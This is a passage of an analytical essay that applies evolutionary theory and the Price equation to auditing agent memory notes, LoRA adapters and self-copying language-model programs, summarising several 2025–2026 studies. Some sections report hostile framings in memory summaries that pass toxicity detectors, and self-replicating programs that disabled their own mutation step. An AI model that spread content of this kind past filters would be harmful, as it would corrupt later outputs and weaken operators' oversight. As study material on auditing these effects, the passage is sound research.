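| Fidelity f | Share at which the trait settles |
|---|---|
| 1.0 | 100% |
| 0.9 | 75% |
| 0.8 | 50% |
| 0.7 | 25% |
| 0.6 or less | 0% |

The chemist Manfred Eigen discovered a limit of this type in 1971 while studying the first self-copying molecules, and called it the error threshold. In *Quasispecies Made Simple*, Bull, Meyers and Lachmann (2005) reduce it to two types, a fitter one and its mutant form. They multiply each type's fitness by the fraction of its offspring that are free of mutations and call the result its replacement rate. The threshold lies where the two rates are equal, and the 0.6 above is the special case in which the less fit type never mutates. Crossing the threshold is called an "error catastrophe", but Bull and colleagues stress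 that the fitter type dwindles gradually as the mutation rate rises. They also stress that losing the fitter type doesn't make the population extinct, so the bank would still be full of notes.

Eigen was mainly concerned with length, because a longer molecule has more places where copying can go wrong. Early molecules had no enzymes to correct errors, so they had to stay short, but a short molecule couldn't hold the instructions for making such enzymes. Notes face a similar limit. Suppose a note keeps its advantage only if several details all survive, and each survives a paraphrase with probability 0.95. The chance that all of them survive is 63% with nine details and just under 60% with ten. If the threshold is 0.6, selection can maintain a note with nine such details but not one with ten.

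Crude notes can also outlast better-adapted ones if they are copied more reliably. An elaborate note that leaves 1.5 descendants on average, 60% of them intact, has a replacement rate of 0.9, while a one-line note that leaves one descendant and always survives paraphrase has a rate of 1.

The threshold is blurred in practice. *The relationship between the error catastrophe, survival of the flattest* states that only some fitness landscapes have one. Bull and colleagues show that it is less sharp in small populations, and that strictly there is no threshold if mutants can turn back into the original type. Such reversals are likely with language models, since a model may write a common phrase without having seen it in any note. If f is 0.5 but 2% of the other notes' descendants acquire the words without inheriting them, carriers settle at about 8% of the bank, compared with about 4% without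 selection.

### When all three conditions hold and nothing changes

Selection and biased inheritance can cancel each other out, as with the tall parents whose offspring are shorter. Godfrey-Smith takes a numerical example from the philosopher Robert Brandon, in which twelve people are split equally among three levels of wealth. The four richest have six offspring between them, the middle four have four and the poorest four have two. Wealth varies, runs in families and goes with having more offspring. But two of the rich group's offspring drop to the middle level and two of the middle group's drop to the bottom, so the next generation again has four people at each level. In the Price equation, the selection term of +0.11 and the transmission term of −0.11 add up to zero.

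Another of his cases shows how averages can mislead. Three short individuals have one short offspring each, and two tall ones have one tall offspring each. A third tall individual has seven offspring, four tall and three short. Tall parents had more offspring, and the average tall parent's offspring were much taller than the average short parent's. Yet half of the twelve offspring are tall, the same proportion as among the parents, because the parent with the most offspring was also the least faithful copier. An auditor who gives every note equal weight when estimating fidelity can be misled in the same way, for instance if the most popular notes are long ones that the agent shortens heavily.

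The effects of selection and copying can also cancel out when selection favours the middle of a range. Suppose a population of 200 notes has 50 short, 100 medium and 50 long. Short and long notes leave an average of half a descendant each, always of the same length as the parent, and medium notes leave 1.5. Of the 150 descendants of medium notes, 100 are medium, 25 short and 25 long, so the next generation has the same mix of lengths as the last. The selection term for length is also zero, so an auditor who looked only at average length would miss strong selection. A different trait reveals it. If z is 0 for medium notes and 1 for all others, the selection term is −0.25 and the transmission term is +0.25.

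Godfrey-Smith describes a sexual version in which individuals with two different forms of a gene do best. Their offspring include both extremes, which restores the same mix in every generation.

These cases matter for safety because a bank with a stable make-up may still be under strong selection. If an operator makes copying more accurate, perhaps by telling the agent to quote old notes word for word, the transmission term shrinks and the trait that selection favours starts to spread.

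### Telling selection from luck

The selection term uses the numbers of descendants that notes actually left, so it includes drift. The simplest way to see how much drift to expect is to imagine that each of N new notes gets its parent at random. The share of new notes whose parents are carriers then varies around p with a standard deviation of

√(p(1 − p)/N).

With p = 0.2, the standard deviation is 0.04 for 100 notes and about 0.013 for 1,000. In the small bank, the selection term of 0.094 is a little over two standard deviations, which chance alone would produce about once in fifty generations. In the large bank, it is more than seven, so chance is not a believable explanation. An auditor without an ancestry graph would see only the overall rise of 0.065, and in the small bank chance would produce a change of that size about one time in ten.

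The formula underestimates drift if a few fragments receive most of the copying for reasons unrelated to the trait. When each parent is a fresh random draw, the standard deviation of the number of descendants per note is about as large as the average. If it is twice the average, the drift figure for 100 notes doubles to 0.08, and a selection term of 0.094 could easily arise by chance. A shuffle test allows for this uneven copying. The auditor keeps each note's number of descendants fixed, randomly reassigns the trait among the notes and recalculates the selection term, repeating this several thousand times. If few of the shuffled values are as large as the real one, chance is an unlikely explanation.

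Drift matters most when a trait is new. In the worked example, a carrier leaves an average of 1.35 descendants that keep the words. If these descendants arise independently, a line that starts from a single note still dies out slightly more than half the time. Repeating the run from the same starting point therefore helps distinguish drift from selection, because drift changes the copies of the bank in different directions, while selection tends to change them in the same direction.

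On Godfrey-Smith's account, as Burian explains, a population drifts to the extent that C and S are low, so that tiny differences or outside circumstances determine which individuals reproduce. If lightning kills one of two identical twins and the other goes on to have children, the difference in their reproduction isn't due to their own traits. Godfrey-Smith doesn't regard drift as a force opposed to selection.

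Bourrat (2019), in *In What Sense Can There Be Evolution by Natural Selection*, thinks this is on the right track but incomplete. In his counterexample, two organisms are equally susceptible to a disease, but only one happens to catch it. Fighting the disease uses up its fat, so it has fewer offspring. The amount of fat is an intrinsic property, yet biologists would call the outcome drift. Bourrat therefore also requires that chance events during the organism's life don't alter the property.

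His amendment is useful for memory banks that store a usage count inside each entry. If the search happens to return a note early, the note's count rises, and if the search favours high counts, the note becomes a parent many times. The count is part of the note, but it first rose by chance, so an auditor should measure S with the counts reset to zero.

### Finding the cause of the extra copies

A trait can pass every statistical test and still have no influence on copying. Suppose notes that contain "carry this lesson forward" also tend to be long, and the search favours long notes. The phrase will then spread along with length. Godfrey-Smith calls this a correlated response and says that only length evolves by natural selection, because a trait evolves this way only if differences in it help cause the differences in reproduction.

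Okasha had hoped to use probabilities to separate selection from drift, by splitting each individual's number of offspring into an expected number and a deviation from it. Godfrey-Smith objects that an individual can reach the expected number by accident, so a match between the expected and actual numbers doesn't show what produced the offspring. He therefore falls back on simply requiring a cause. He concedes that such causes may be hard to find in nature. They are easier to find in a pipeline, because its operator can run experiments on it.

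In a randomised retention experiment, the operator suspends the usual clean-up rule for a random part of the bank and deletes notes there by lottery. If carriers outlast other notes under the rule but not under the lottery, the rule causes their longer survival. The result doesn't show whether the rule responds to the words, to length or to something else that carriers have in common.

Assigning the words at random tests whether they cause the extra copying. The operator takes 200 notes without the words, adds them to a random half and adds neutral words of equal length to the rest. Because the assignment is random, the two groups should be alike in age, topic and everything else. If the groups then average 1.5 and 0.9 descendants, with the scatter expected from independent copying, the difference of 0.6 has a standard error of about 0.15, so a hundred notes in each group are enough to detect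 an effect of this size. If the difference disappears, the words were only correlated with whatever caused the extra copying.

The operator should do this on a separate copy of the pipeline, since the treatment spreads the trait under suspicion. The altered notes should also be few compared with the total in the bank. Otherwise they will compete with each other, and their advantage will look smaller than it is.

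### Self-replicating language models

In *Self-Replicating Language Models*, Hintze (2026) tested the conditions separately in programs that copy themselves by way of a language model. Each program, or genome, is a text that, when run, trains a small new model to reproduce that same text. Software that Hintze calls "the box" then prompts the model and records its output, which becomes the offspring's genome. The model picks each character with some randomness, so the output sometimes contains errors, which are the mutations. The box never edits a genome or chooses what an offspring will be.

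Hintze began with heredity. In each of three generations, 14 or 15 of 20 recitations were exact. The rest all contained errors that broke the program, as happens when C is very low. He then added about a thousand characters of comments, which the computer ignores when it runs the program. One error in a comment harmlessly turned "ever" into "evs." All 20 offspring of this mutant inherited the error, as did all 20 offspring of one of them.

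To test selection, he needed mutations to change fitness more gradually. He moved the training settings into 48 short lines of arithmetic that could change without stopping the program, and chose settings so poor that only about 5.5% of recitations were exact. A population of 100 of these programs then reproduced under a fixed computing budget. After 16 generations, the rate of exact copies had reached 92%, and all 88 working programs descended from the ancestor through the same two mutations. This was a single population, but two successive sweeps and a rise of that size are hard to explain by drift.

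In an earlier run, Hintze chose parents by how quickly they replicated. A mutant with ruined settings hardly trained its model, which made it very fast, and in generation 17 it took 99 of the 100 places as parent. Its offspring couldn't reproduce, and the population died out in the next generation. Someone auditing a pipeline should check that a fragment's copies can have descendants before counting them towards its fitness.

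Variation can also run out. In another set of experiments, the programs copied their model's weights directly, with small random changes, while selection favoured skill at a simple block-catching game. Hintze ran 100 populations at each of four mutation rates. Average scores rose from 50% to no more than 60%, and at the highest rate most populations died out as harmful changes accumulated. Twelve populations at that rate survived because their members had come to write a character that turned the mutating instruction into a comment. Selection favoured the resulting perfect copying because it never produced broken offspring, but it also stopped these populations from evolving.

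Hintze's results also support O'Connor's doubts about a single score for heredity. He trained a new model from scratch on two billion tokens, or pieces of text, generated by a public language model with 0.6 billion parameters. The new model reproduced the genome almost perfectly, but on standard tests it beat random guessing by only about a third as much as its parent did.

In three longer experiments, Hintze followed single lineages to see what happens to parts of a genome that are not under selection. A game-playing table that was under selection reached a perfect score in 107 steps. In another lineage, 26 of 100 lines of facts changed over 300 steps, although the model could still answer 84 of the 100 questions. The third carried a short story that shrank from 2,141 characters to 1,282. Hintze attributes such losses to drift, but fitness in the story's lineage depended partly on the resources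 used in copying, and a shorter story uses fewer, so selection may have caused some of the shrinkage. Rerunning the lineage without counting the story's share of those resources in the fitness measure would show how much.

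## Auditing adapters that are merged, cloned and shared

An adapter is a separate file, so it is easier to count than a note or a phrase. An auditor has to find out who or what copies the adapter, and whether anything about it affects how many copies are made.

Everything a low-rank adapter has learned is in its two thin matrices, B and A. An operator can therefore remove it by subtracting their product BA from the base model's weights, or install it on another machine that already has the same base. In *PopuLoRA*, Creus Castanyer, Bradway and colleagues (2026) trained eight adapters together on one base with seven billion weights. They reported that sharing the base's computation kept the running time to 80 hours, compared with 61 for a single adapter on the same hardware.

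Recombining adapters is also cheap, but it is less tidy than it looks. The sum of two products, B₁A₁ + B₂A₂, can have twice the rank of either one, so it may not fit in a file of the original size. Many merging methods avoid this by averaging the thin matrices themselves. For two parents in equal parts, the child's product is then

½(B₁ + B₂) · ½(A₁ + A₂) = ¼(B₁A₁ + B₂A₂ + B₁A₂ + B₂A₁).

The last two terms come from neither parent. In an extreme case, B₂ = −B₁ and A₂ = −A₁. Both parents then make the same change to the base model, but their matrices average to zero, so the child makes no change. Creus Castanyer and colleagues found mixed terms of this kind in one of their merging methods. It is therefore better to measure heredity in merged adapters by what the adapters do than by the numbers in their files.

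Even a perfect copy of an adapter can lose its traits when it is loaded onto a different base model. Kumaresan took sixteen trained adapters and loaded them, unchanged, onto two earlier versions of their base model, saved before its training had finished. The variance in performance among the adapters fell to about 15% of its value on the base they had trained with. Of 128 combinations of adapter, subject and earlier base, 86 made no noticeable difference to the base model, 42 improved it slightly and none made it worse.

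### Four designs

| Design | Variation | Heredity | Differences in reproduction | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One adapter, trained once and frozen | None | Nothing to compare | None | No population |
| A router choosing among fixed adapters | Yes | No offspring | None | Unequal use, no selection |
| A program that deletes weak adapters and clones strong ones with changes | Yes, renewed by mutation | Usually high | Yes, set by a score | Darwinian population |
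| A public hub where people fine-tune and merge uploads | Yes, a great deal | Yes, but uneven | Yes, very large | Meets the minimum, but the causes of reproduction are unknown |

A frozen adapter can't evolve by selection, even if its owner installs it on a thousand servers, because the copies are all identical. Selection can act once somebody retrains some of the copies and uses the retrained versions as the starting point for more.

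### A router's favourites

A router is a small network that decides which adapters process each input. The router in Kumaresan's baseline system picked four adapters out of sixteen. After training, it picked the same four for biology, code, general text and science, leaving the other twelve unused.

He blames the way the router turned its scores into shares that had to add up to one, so raising one adapter's share lowered all the others. An adapter outside the chosen four also got no training signal, so it could not improve and be chosen later. The adapters did compete, but only for work, since all sixteen were still there at the end and none had offspring.

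The Price equation gives the same answer. If every adapter carries over to the next period, each has a fitness w of 1. The covariance between w and any trait is then zero, however unevenly traffic is distributed among the adapters.

Now suppose that the operator starts a monthly clean-up, deleting four idle adapters to save memory and cloning the four busiest to share the load. The four favourites now leave two descendants each, counting themselves, and the twelve idle adapters leave an average of two-thirds. With p = 0.25, the selection term is

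0.25 × 0.75 × (2 − 0.667) = 0.25,

so the favoured type goes from a quarter of the population to a half in one month. If the router treats clones like their originals, it reaches three-quarters in the second month and takes over completely in the third. The router itself hasn't changed. The clean-up turned its preferences into differences in reproduction.

Links between use and copying may be harder to spot than a monthly clean-up. An engineer who always starts the next adapter from the one with the most traffic has created such a link, perhaps without thinking of it as a rule. If usage figures influence only what gets deleted, the result is culling, so an auditor should look for every point at which they influence what people or programs clone, merge or retrain.

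### A life cycle for adapters

Kumaresan then tested what happens when adapters do reproduce. Each run trained the sixteen adapters for 25,000 steps on a small base model with about 150 million weights. After the first 2,000 steps, and then every 1,000, the program replaced the lowest-scoring adapter. Before deleting that adapter, it blended 20% of the adapter's weights into its nearest neighbour. The replacement was a mutated clone of a successful adapter 70% of the time and a random new adapter 30%.

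The mutations add noise to the strengths of the main directions in the adapter's update, and clones also inherit their parent's mutation rate.

The full system differed from the baseline in three ways: it had the life cycle, a redesigned router, and a fitness score worked out separately for each subject. Kumaresan ran five of the eight possible combinations, each from three random starting points. He measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. These are the averages for four of the five:

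| Router | Life cycle | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Old | Off | 13.34 |
| Old | On | 13.73 |
| New | Off | 12.77 |
| New | On | 13.14 |

The life cycle made perplexity about 3% worse with either router. With only three runs per combination, the evidence is moderate (p = 0.047 with the old router and 0.074 with the new). The fifth combination showed that scoring by subject made no difference. All the improvement came from the new router, which gives each adapter its own gate instead of a share of a fixed total, keeps every gate at least slightly open, and uses a richer summary of the input. The complete system beat the baseline on average, but by too little to rule out chance (p = 0.19).

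So a population that meets all of Lewontin's conditions, under a score meant to reward usefulness, did slightly worse than the same adapters left alone. A possible reason appears in the log of one run, which records 22 deletions. Thirteen of the deleted adapters had a fitness score of exactly 0 and the other nine had exactly −0.015625, which are at or near the smallest values the scoring could register. If several adapters were tied at such a score, the choice between them had little to do with their merits. Nine of the 22 were also no more than about 1,000 steps old. Each had replaced a deleted adapter in one round and was deleted in the next, before training had made it useful.

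The same log contains a misleading correlation. The amount of weight an adapter could have received from dying neighbours correlates almost perfectly with the number of rounds it survived (r = 0.999). But age correlates about as well with survival (r = 0.997), since an older adapter has seen more deaths and outlived more rounds. Kumaresan concludes that the link between inheritance and survival is an effect of age.

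He also tried switching off the blending. Perplexity rose by 3.2% from one starting point, fell by 1.7% from another and barely changed from the third. In an earlier draft he had concluded that blending was harmless, but he withdrew that claim after finding that he had used the wrong kind of average. Deletion, cloning, mutation and blending all remain possible causes.

### When evolutionary search helped

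Kumaresan had also run smaller experiments on an artificial language with 128 tokens and four "subjects". He compared gradient descent with an evolution strategy, which tries many random variations of a set of weights and moves the weights towards the variations that score best.

Evolutionary search clearly beat gradient descent in one situation. He first trained each adapter on a single subject, then froze them all and reset the router, so the only task left was to match adapters to subjects. Evolutionary search closed 56% of the gap between a random router and a perfect one, while gradient descent closed 0.2%. The router uses only the four adapters it picks, so gradient descent gets no information about what would have happened with the other twelve. In evolutionary search, random variation sometimes changes which adapters are picked, and the score then shows whether the change helped.

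When the adapters themselves still had to learn, the advantage disappeared:

- From random starting weights, evolutionary search did slightly better than gradient descent, but both stayed close to blind guessing.
- After 5,000 steps of gradient training, switching to evolutionary search undid part of the progress, while more gradient descent added to it. Using smaller variations made the damage worse.
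- Starting with evolutionary search and finishing with gradient descent gave a loss of 4.69, against 4.39 for gradient descent alone in the same number of steps.

Kumaresan takes these results as a guide to what the life cycle should do, and the direction does match, but the comparison is loose. In the artificial language, either the router's weights varied or the router and all the adapters varied as one block, so no single adapter had offspring of its own. The experiments are evidence about evolutionary search as a training method, but they provide little evidence about selection among adapters.

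### Teachers and students

Creus Castanyer and colleagues apply selection to adapters that also train against each other. Their main experiment has four teacher adapters, which write programming problems, and four student adapters, which try to solve them. A program runs the code and checks the answers. A student gains reward for correct solutions. A teacher's reward is the share of attempts that fail, or zero if every attempt fails, which discourages impossible problems.

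Both groups learn by gradient descent for 200 steps. Every 10 steps, the program also ranks them by their results against each other and replaces the lowest-ranked teacher and the lowest-ranked student with offspring of the top-ranked ones. The ranking marks down adapters with few matches as well as those with poor results, so an adapter can be replaced because its record is short.

Eight methods produced offspring, four from one parent and four from two. One mutation adds noise to a random third of the adapter's layers and copies the rest exactly. Another deletes some of the main directions in the update. Among the two-parent methods, one takes each layer whole from either parent. Another starts at the first parent and moves toward the second, usually past it.

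Heredity appears strong. In a separate test, mutated offspring started close to their parents' level rather than the base model's, and offspring made by any of the eight methods caught up within 10 to 20 steps of further training. But the program removes the weakest every 10 steps, so new offspring may be removed before they catch up, much as in Kumaresan's system.

A teacher's fitness also depends on which students are around, so an unchanged teacher can drop in the ranking because the students have improved. In the experiment, the lead passed back and forth between the two groups, and the problems grew more complex. When a single adapter wrote problems for itself, they became simpler, and by step 100 it was producing programs that only multiplied a number by three.

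Whether selection contributed to this is much less clear. The table gives the percentage of test problems solved, with teachers before students:

| Adapters | Average of ten tests | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|
| One, teaching itself | 42.3 | 16.5 |
| One teacher, one student | 44.9 / 45.4 | 16.6 / 17.3 |
| Four teachers, four students | 44.9 / 45.5 | 27.1 / 27.4 |
| Eight of each, after half the training | 42.6 / 42.5 | 21.1 / 20.9 |

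With one teacher and one student, selection has nothing to act on, but the pair does as well on average as the population of eight. Creus Castanyer and colleagues call the separation of the two roles the primary driver. The larger population has a big lead on LiveCodeBench, a set of recent competition problems, and this may be partly due to selection or to the greater variety of opponents. They report no run with four teachers and four students but no replacement, which would distinguish the two explanations.

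### Evolving models or evolving adapters?

*Nature-Inspired Population-Based Evolution of Large Language Models* (Zhang, Ye and colleagues, 2026), presented at the 2026 meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics, describes the most explicitly biological design of the three. A population of language models evolves by crossover, mutation and selection. The paper's definition allows the evolving part to be a whole model or a subset of its weights. The preprint of the same title (Zhang, Ye and colleagues, 2025) shows that only the adapters varied in the experiments, while all the "models" shared one frozen base with two billion weights.

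The population began as random mixtures of ten adapters, each trained on a different type of material. An adapter's fitness was its score on 200 examples of a new task. In each of ten rounds, the program chose pairs of parents with probability proportional to their scores and averaged their weights, giving the better parent a slightly larger share. It also added small random changes to some adapters. Then it kept the top scorers and filled the remaining places at random, with the odds weighted by score.

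That lottery is a mild form of selection. An adapter that scores 35% is only 17% more likely to win a place than one that scores 30%. The scores are also noisy, since a score of 35% on 200 examples has a standard error of over three percentage points. The difference between two adapters' scores is probably less noisy than this suggests, because both answer the same questions.

Averaging reduces variation, a problem that biologists worried about before they understood genes. If children are an even blend of two parents picked at random, the variance among the children is half of that among the parents, and after ten generations only about a thousandth of it remains. The program crossed only some of its adapters in each round, so it would have lost variation more slowly, and mutation restored some. Taking whole layers from either parent, as one of the *PopuLoRA* methods does, avoids most of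 the problem because the layers stay intact and can be separated again later.

On twelve test sets, the basic system beat the best of the original ten adapters by about 16% on average, in relative terms. An extended version raised the average to 24%, with a maximum of 55% on DROP, a test of reasoning about written passages. But the extended version also uses two methods that are not natural selection. It lets each adapter learn from the best and worst in the population, and it combines the answers of the top three.

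Zhang and colleagues ran the control that is missing from *PopuLoRA*. On three of the test sets, they had the extended system choose survivors at random and left everything else in place. Scores fell by 15% on average, more than when they removed any other component. Removing crossover lowered scores by less than 4%, and removing mutation by less than 5%. This is good evidence that selection on adapters improved the system by the measure the experimenters had chosen.

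Its success doesn't necessarily contradict Kumaresan's result. His adapters were still learning by gradient descent while the life cycle deleted them, whereas these adapters had finished training before the evolution started, and only the evolutionary program changed them afterwards. That could plausibly explain the different results, but the tasks and base models differ too.

### Family trees on a public hub

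On a public hub, people decide separately, thousands of times over, which adapters to copy. Nobody sets a fitness score, so an auditor has to study the records of copying because there is no selection rule to inspect.

The largest set of records is the one Laufer and colleagues collected from Hugging Face in 2025, which includes lineages nearly 40 generations deep. To measure heredity, they treated each model's metadata (its labels for licence, language, task and so on) as its DNA and compared the wording between relatives. Models from the same family were much more alike than models picked at random, which is enough for heredity in Godfrey-Smith's sense. This comparison left out adapters and merges. Merges complicate the trees and were rare. Adapters were far less likely than fully fine-tuned models to have offspring, so most adapter lineages on the hub probably stop after one generation.

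Copying fidelity varied by trait. Parent and child had different licences in 15% of about 320,000 cases, and different tasks in 23%. By the threshold from the previous section, if 85% of offspring keep a licence, models carrying it would need about 18% more offspring than other models for the licence to persist by selection alone. This estimate is rough because 85% is an average over all licences and uploaders can also restore a lost licence.

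Laufer and colleagues found that sibling models resembled each other more than they resembled their parent. If each child had changed at random, siblings would differ more from each other than from the parent, so people who adapt the same model evidently tend to change it in the same ways. Licences moved from restrictive to permissive, sometimes apparently against the terms of the parent's licence. Lists of supported languages shrank towards English alone. Descriptions became about half as long, and roughly 30% of derivative models had descriptions with wording that indicates automatic generation.

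Laufer and colleagues suggest that environmental pressures lie behind these trends. Even if they are right, the trends need not be natural selection. The changes they measured, between parent and child, belong to the transmission term of the Price equation. If uploaders prefer permissive licences and switch to them, such licences will spread even if every model has the same number of offspring. Selection would require models with permissive licences to attract more derivatives, and the study doesn't report a test of that.

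The dataset is public and includes the family links, so somebody could compare the number of derivatives of models that differ in licence but are similar in age, size and publisher. It would still be hard to rule out fame as a cause of any difference. A publisher could run a stronger test by uploading several pairs of near-identical adapters, varying only the description or the licence at random, and counting what people build on each. The count would miss some descendants because the family trees contain only the parents that uploaders declare.

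## Auditing memories that agents write, retrieve and rewrite

A person who downloads an adapter chooses to copy it, and the copy is exact. A memory entry, by contrast, gains a descendant only when an agent reads it during a task and then writes something that resembles it. An auditor therefore has to look for copying in what the agent does between one search of the memory bank and the next.

### From a retrieved entry to a new one

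EHRAgent, a program that answers clinicians' questions about patient records by writing code, goes through these steps:

1. A clinician asks a question, and software searches the bank for the four past questions most similar to it.
2. The software pastes those questions, with the code that answered them, into the model's input as examples.
3. The model writes code for the new question.
4. A storage rule determines whether the new question and its code become an entry.
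5. From time to time, a deletion rule removes old entries.

Copying happens in step 3 if the new code carries over something from the examples. Step 3 also introduces variation, because the question is new and the model's output is partly random. Steps 1 and 4 give some entries more offspring than others, and step 5 lets some last longer.

The number of descendants that an entry leaves over a period is then roughly

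w = s + ra/K.

Here s is 1 if the entry survives and 0 if it doesn't, r is the number of tasks that retrieve it, a is the share of those tasks whose output the agent stores, and K is the number of entries each task retrieves. Dividing by K splits the credit for a new entry evenly among its candidate parents, which is only a first guess until someone runs the removal test. If an entry survives and EHRAgent retrieves it in 12 tasks, with K = 4, and stores a third of the outputs, then w = 1 + (12 × ⅓)/4 = 2, compared with 1 for an entry that survives without contributing to any new ones.

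The storage and deletion rules can make a and s depend on how useful an entry is, but r depends mainly on how often new tasks resemble the entry's original task.

Common designs differ in which of these steps they include:

| Design | Copying and change | Unequal survival or reproduction | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Append-only log that no later task reads | None | None | No population |
| Log that tasks search by similarity | The agent imitates old entries and adapts them to new tasks | Entries that resemble frequent tasks have more offspring | Can meet all three conditions |
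| The same log with deletion by usage | As above | Popular entries also last longer | Stronger selection for being retrieved |
| Periodic summarising | The model repeats some points, alters others and drops the rest | Some points may reach many summaries | Often change without selection |
| Memory shared between agents | One agent's entry shapes what other agents write | Entries that suit many agents' tasks have more offspring | As for a single agent, with more copying |

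*Learning on the Job* (2026) describes customer-service agents that share a memory. Each agent has tools for searching past lessons, saving new ones for future agents and reporting which retrieved lessons were relevant. *Governed Collaborative Memory as Artificial Selection in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) treats the approval of shared memories as a form of breeding, on the grounds that some of them are "becoming heritable". Agents propose variants, and a review process admits some to the shared memory and rejects others.

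Another design, *Prism* (2026), deliberately applies selection. It defines an entry's fitness as the share of its recent retrievals that led to a well-rated answer, and it uses the replicator equation to adjust the system's confidence in each entry. But this success rate doesn't measure how many descendants an entry has. An entry retrieved twice with two good results scores as well as one that helped in 200 tasks out of 200. Confidence is also a weight on a single entry, much like the "mass" of a neuron in Shah and Khan's model, so raising it creates no offspring unless it also affects which entries the agent imitates.

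### How closely agents follow their records

Xiong, Lin and colleagues measured this kind of imitation in *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*. They ran EHRAgent on 2,392 questions, the driving agent AgentDriver on 2,000 traffic situations and a network intrusion detector on 1,200 cases, mostly with GPT-4o-mini. The more a new task resembled the one in a retrieved record, the more the agent's output resembled the recorded output, a pattern they call "experience-following".

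The correlation has two weaknesses as evidence of heredity. First, similar tasks call for similar answers, whether or not the agent looks at its records. Second, Xiong and colleagues compared running averages, which could both rise simply because a fuller bank contains closer matches.

A second experiment, on AgentDriver, comes closer to testing parentage. It kept the retrieved situations the same but replaced the agent's own recorded routes with correct ones. Performance differed at once, so the parent's content affected the offspring. When the agent stored all its outputs, or only those that a language model approved, the gap widened during the run as faulty routes became examples for more faulty routes.

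The choice of storage rule made a large difference for two of the three agents. These are the percentages of tasks that each agent got right:

| Storage rule | EHRAgent | AgentDriver | Intrusion detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add nothing to the starting records | 16.9 | 40.5 | 60.3 |
| Add every output | 13.0 | 32.5 | 60.0 |
| Add outputs that a language model approves | 31.4 | 37.0 | 60.7 |
| Add outputs that pass a check against the known answer | 38.9 | 50.9 | 63.3 |

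The last rule stands in for a careful human reviewer. When the agent stores everything, a is 1 for every entry, so a wrong entry has as many offspring as a right one that the search returns equally often. The strict rule makes a depend on correctness. Selection could explain its success, but adding hundreds of correct examples to the bank would help the agent even if every example had the same number of descendants. Counting each entry's descendants would separate the two effects.

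Deletion by usage removed entries that the search had seldom returned over a set period. Together with the strict storage rule, it shrank the banks by 60% to 83% and lowered accuracy by at most 1.5 percentage points, so most entries had evidently contributed little.

Another rule deleted entries that the agent had used several times with poor average results. With the strict check as judge, the rule raised accuracy for all three agents, by up to 4.3 points. With a language model as judge, it lowered the intrusion detector's accuracy from 60.7% to 53.1% and AgentDriver's from 37.0% to 34.0%.

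The entries this rule deleted tended to match a task well but have little influence on the output. In evolutionary terms, they were poor at passing on their traits. A rule meant to remove unhelpful entries can thus raise the average fidelity of heredity in the bank. This helps if the surviving entries are correct, but if the judge is unreliable, the agent may copy the remaining mistakes more faithfully.

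Comparing wording alone will miss some of this heredity. *State Contamination in Memory-Augmented LLM Agents* (Wang, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) found that a summary of a hostile conversation can pass standard toxicity detectors and still preserve a hostile framing that influences later text. Memory entries can also affect unrelated tasks. *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents* (Dabas, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) tested agents in 105 scenarios where stored preferences, such as cost-consciousness, didn't apply. These preferences worsened the settings that agents chose for their tools in 38% to 83% of cases, depending on the model, compared with 5% to 12% for neutral memories.

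*From Reflection to Co-Evolution* (2026) measures a memory's influence directly. It replays the decision from which the agent drew the memory, this time with the memory in view, and checks whether the choice shifts in the intended direction. Sometimes the choice shifted the wrong way, so that a lesson from a failure made the failed action more likely. The content of such a memory is a poor guide to what its descendants will be like.

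### Lessons that get worse with rewriting

In many systems, a model condenses records into general lessons instead of keeping them in full, and revises the lessons as new records arrive. This process is called consolidation. *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested consolidation on ARC-AGI puzzles, in which the solver must infer the rule that turns one grid of coloured squares into another.

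The experiment began with 19 puzzles that GPT-5.4 could solve without any memory. The model then received the correct solutions one by one and updated its lessons after each. After ten rounds, it could solve only about 53% of the same puzzles. (The paper's abstract gives 54% as the share it failed, but in the body 54% is the share it still solved.) When the model instead wrote its lessons from all the solutions in a single update, it still solved every puzzle after 50 rounds of refreshing.

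The loss also appeared in ten runs on a larger set of 33 puzzles. Average accuracy fell from 58.5% without memory to 38.5% after ten rounds of updates, and 13 of the puzzles went unsolved in all ten runs.

Four newer models, each with full control over its own memory, improved at first but had declined by step 400. Three ended at or below their level without memory, while Claude Sonnet 5 stayed eight points above its own. Measuring from the peak of a noisy series exaggerates the decline, but two of the drops were 22 points, which is hard to explain as noise.

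Poor heredity explains much of this without selection. When a model rewrites a lesson in place, the old version has exactly one successor, as an overwritten adapter does. The whole change therefore belongs to the transmission term of the Price equation.

Zhang's web page *Useful memories become faulty when continuously updated by LLMs* includes a lesson from puzzles about recolouring the largest object. In round 1, the lesson gave "max size" as an example of what to compute. By round 50, it mentioned only the maximum of an unnamed "numeric attribute". A small chance of loss at each rewrite is enough to produce this result, since a detail with a 98% chance of surviving each rewrite has only a 37% chance of surviving 49.

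The losses also follow a pattern. Zhang argues that each rewrite is a fresh sample from the model, so the text moves towards the model's generic version of a good lesson. *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (2026) describes a similar drift, in which repeated summarising made a user's mild preference more and more extreme.

An experiment on the update step helps to separate the causes. Zhang, Lin and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 the same puzzles in the same order but restricted what it could see or do when it updated its lessons:

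| Permitted update | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Rewrite lessons in place | 43.2 |
| Only add lessons, with the old ones visible | 50.0 |
| Add and delete lessons, but not edit them | 64.0 |
| Only add lessons, with the old ones hidden | 70.0 |
| Write no lessons and keep the raw records | 76.6 |

Zhang and colleagues call rewriting in place the most damaging step. Forbidding it while still allowing deletion gained 20.8 points. But hiding the old lessons gained almost as much, 20.0 points over the version that could also only add. A lesson that the model writes without seeing the old ones has no parents in the store, so it can't inherit their mistakes. A store built this way has no lineages for selection to act on, yet it worked better. (The visible lessons may also have discouraged the model from adding similar ones, so inheritance may not explain the whole difference.)

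Deleting lessons as well as adding them raised accuracy by 14 points over only adding them. With deletion, some lessons in the store survived and others didn't, and the survivors could influence new lessons, so if selection was at work, it improved accuracy.

Selection could still favour the wrong lessons elsewhere. Over a series of 15 tasks in the simulated laboratory ScienceWorld, a single store that the model kept revising gained over-general lessons about five times as fast as stores it built separately for each task. General lessons may survive more mergers than specific ones, which would be selection, or rewriting may turn specific lessons into general ones, which would be biased transmission. To separate these effects, an auditor could label every lesson as general or specific before an update, trace its successors and put the counts into the Price equation.

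### Refining a whole harness during one run

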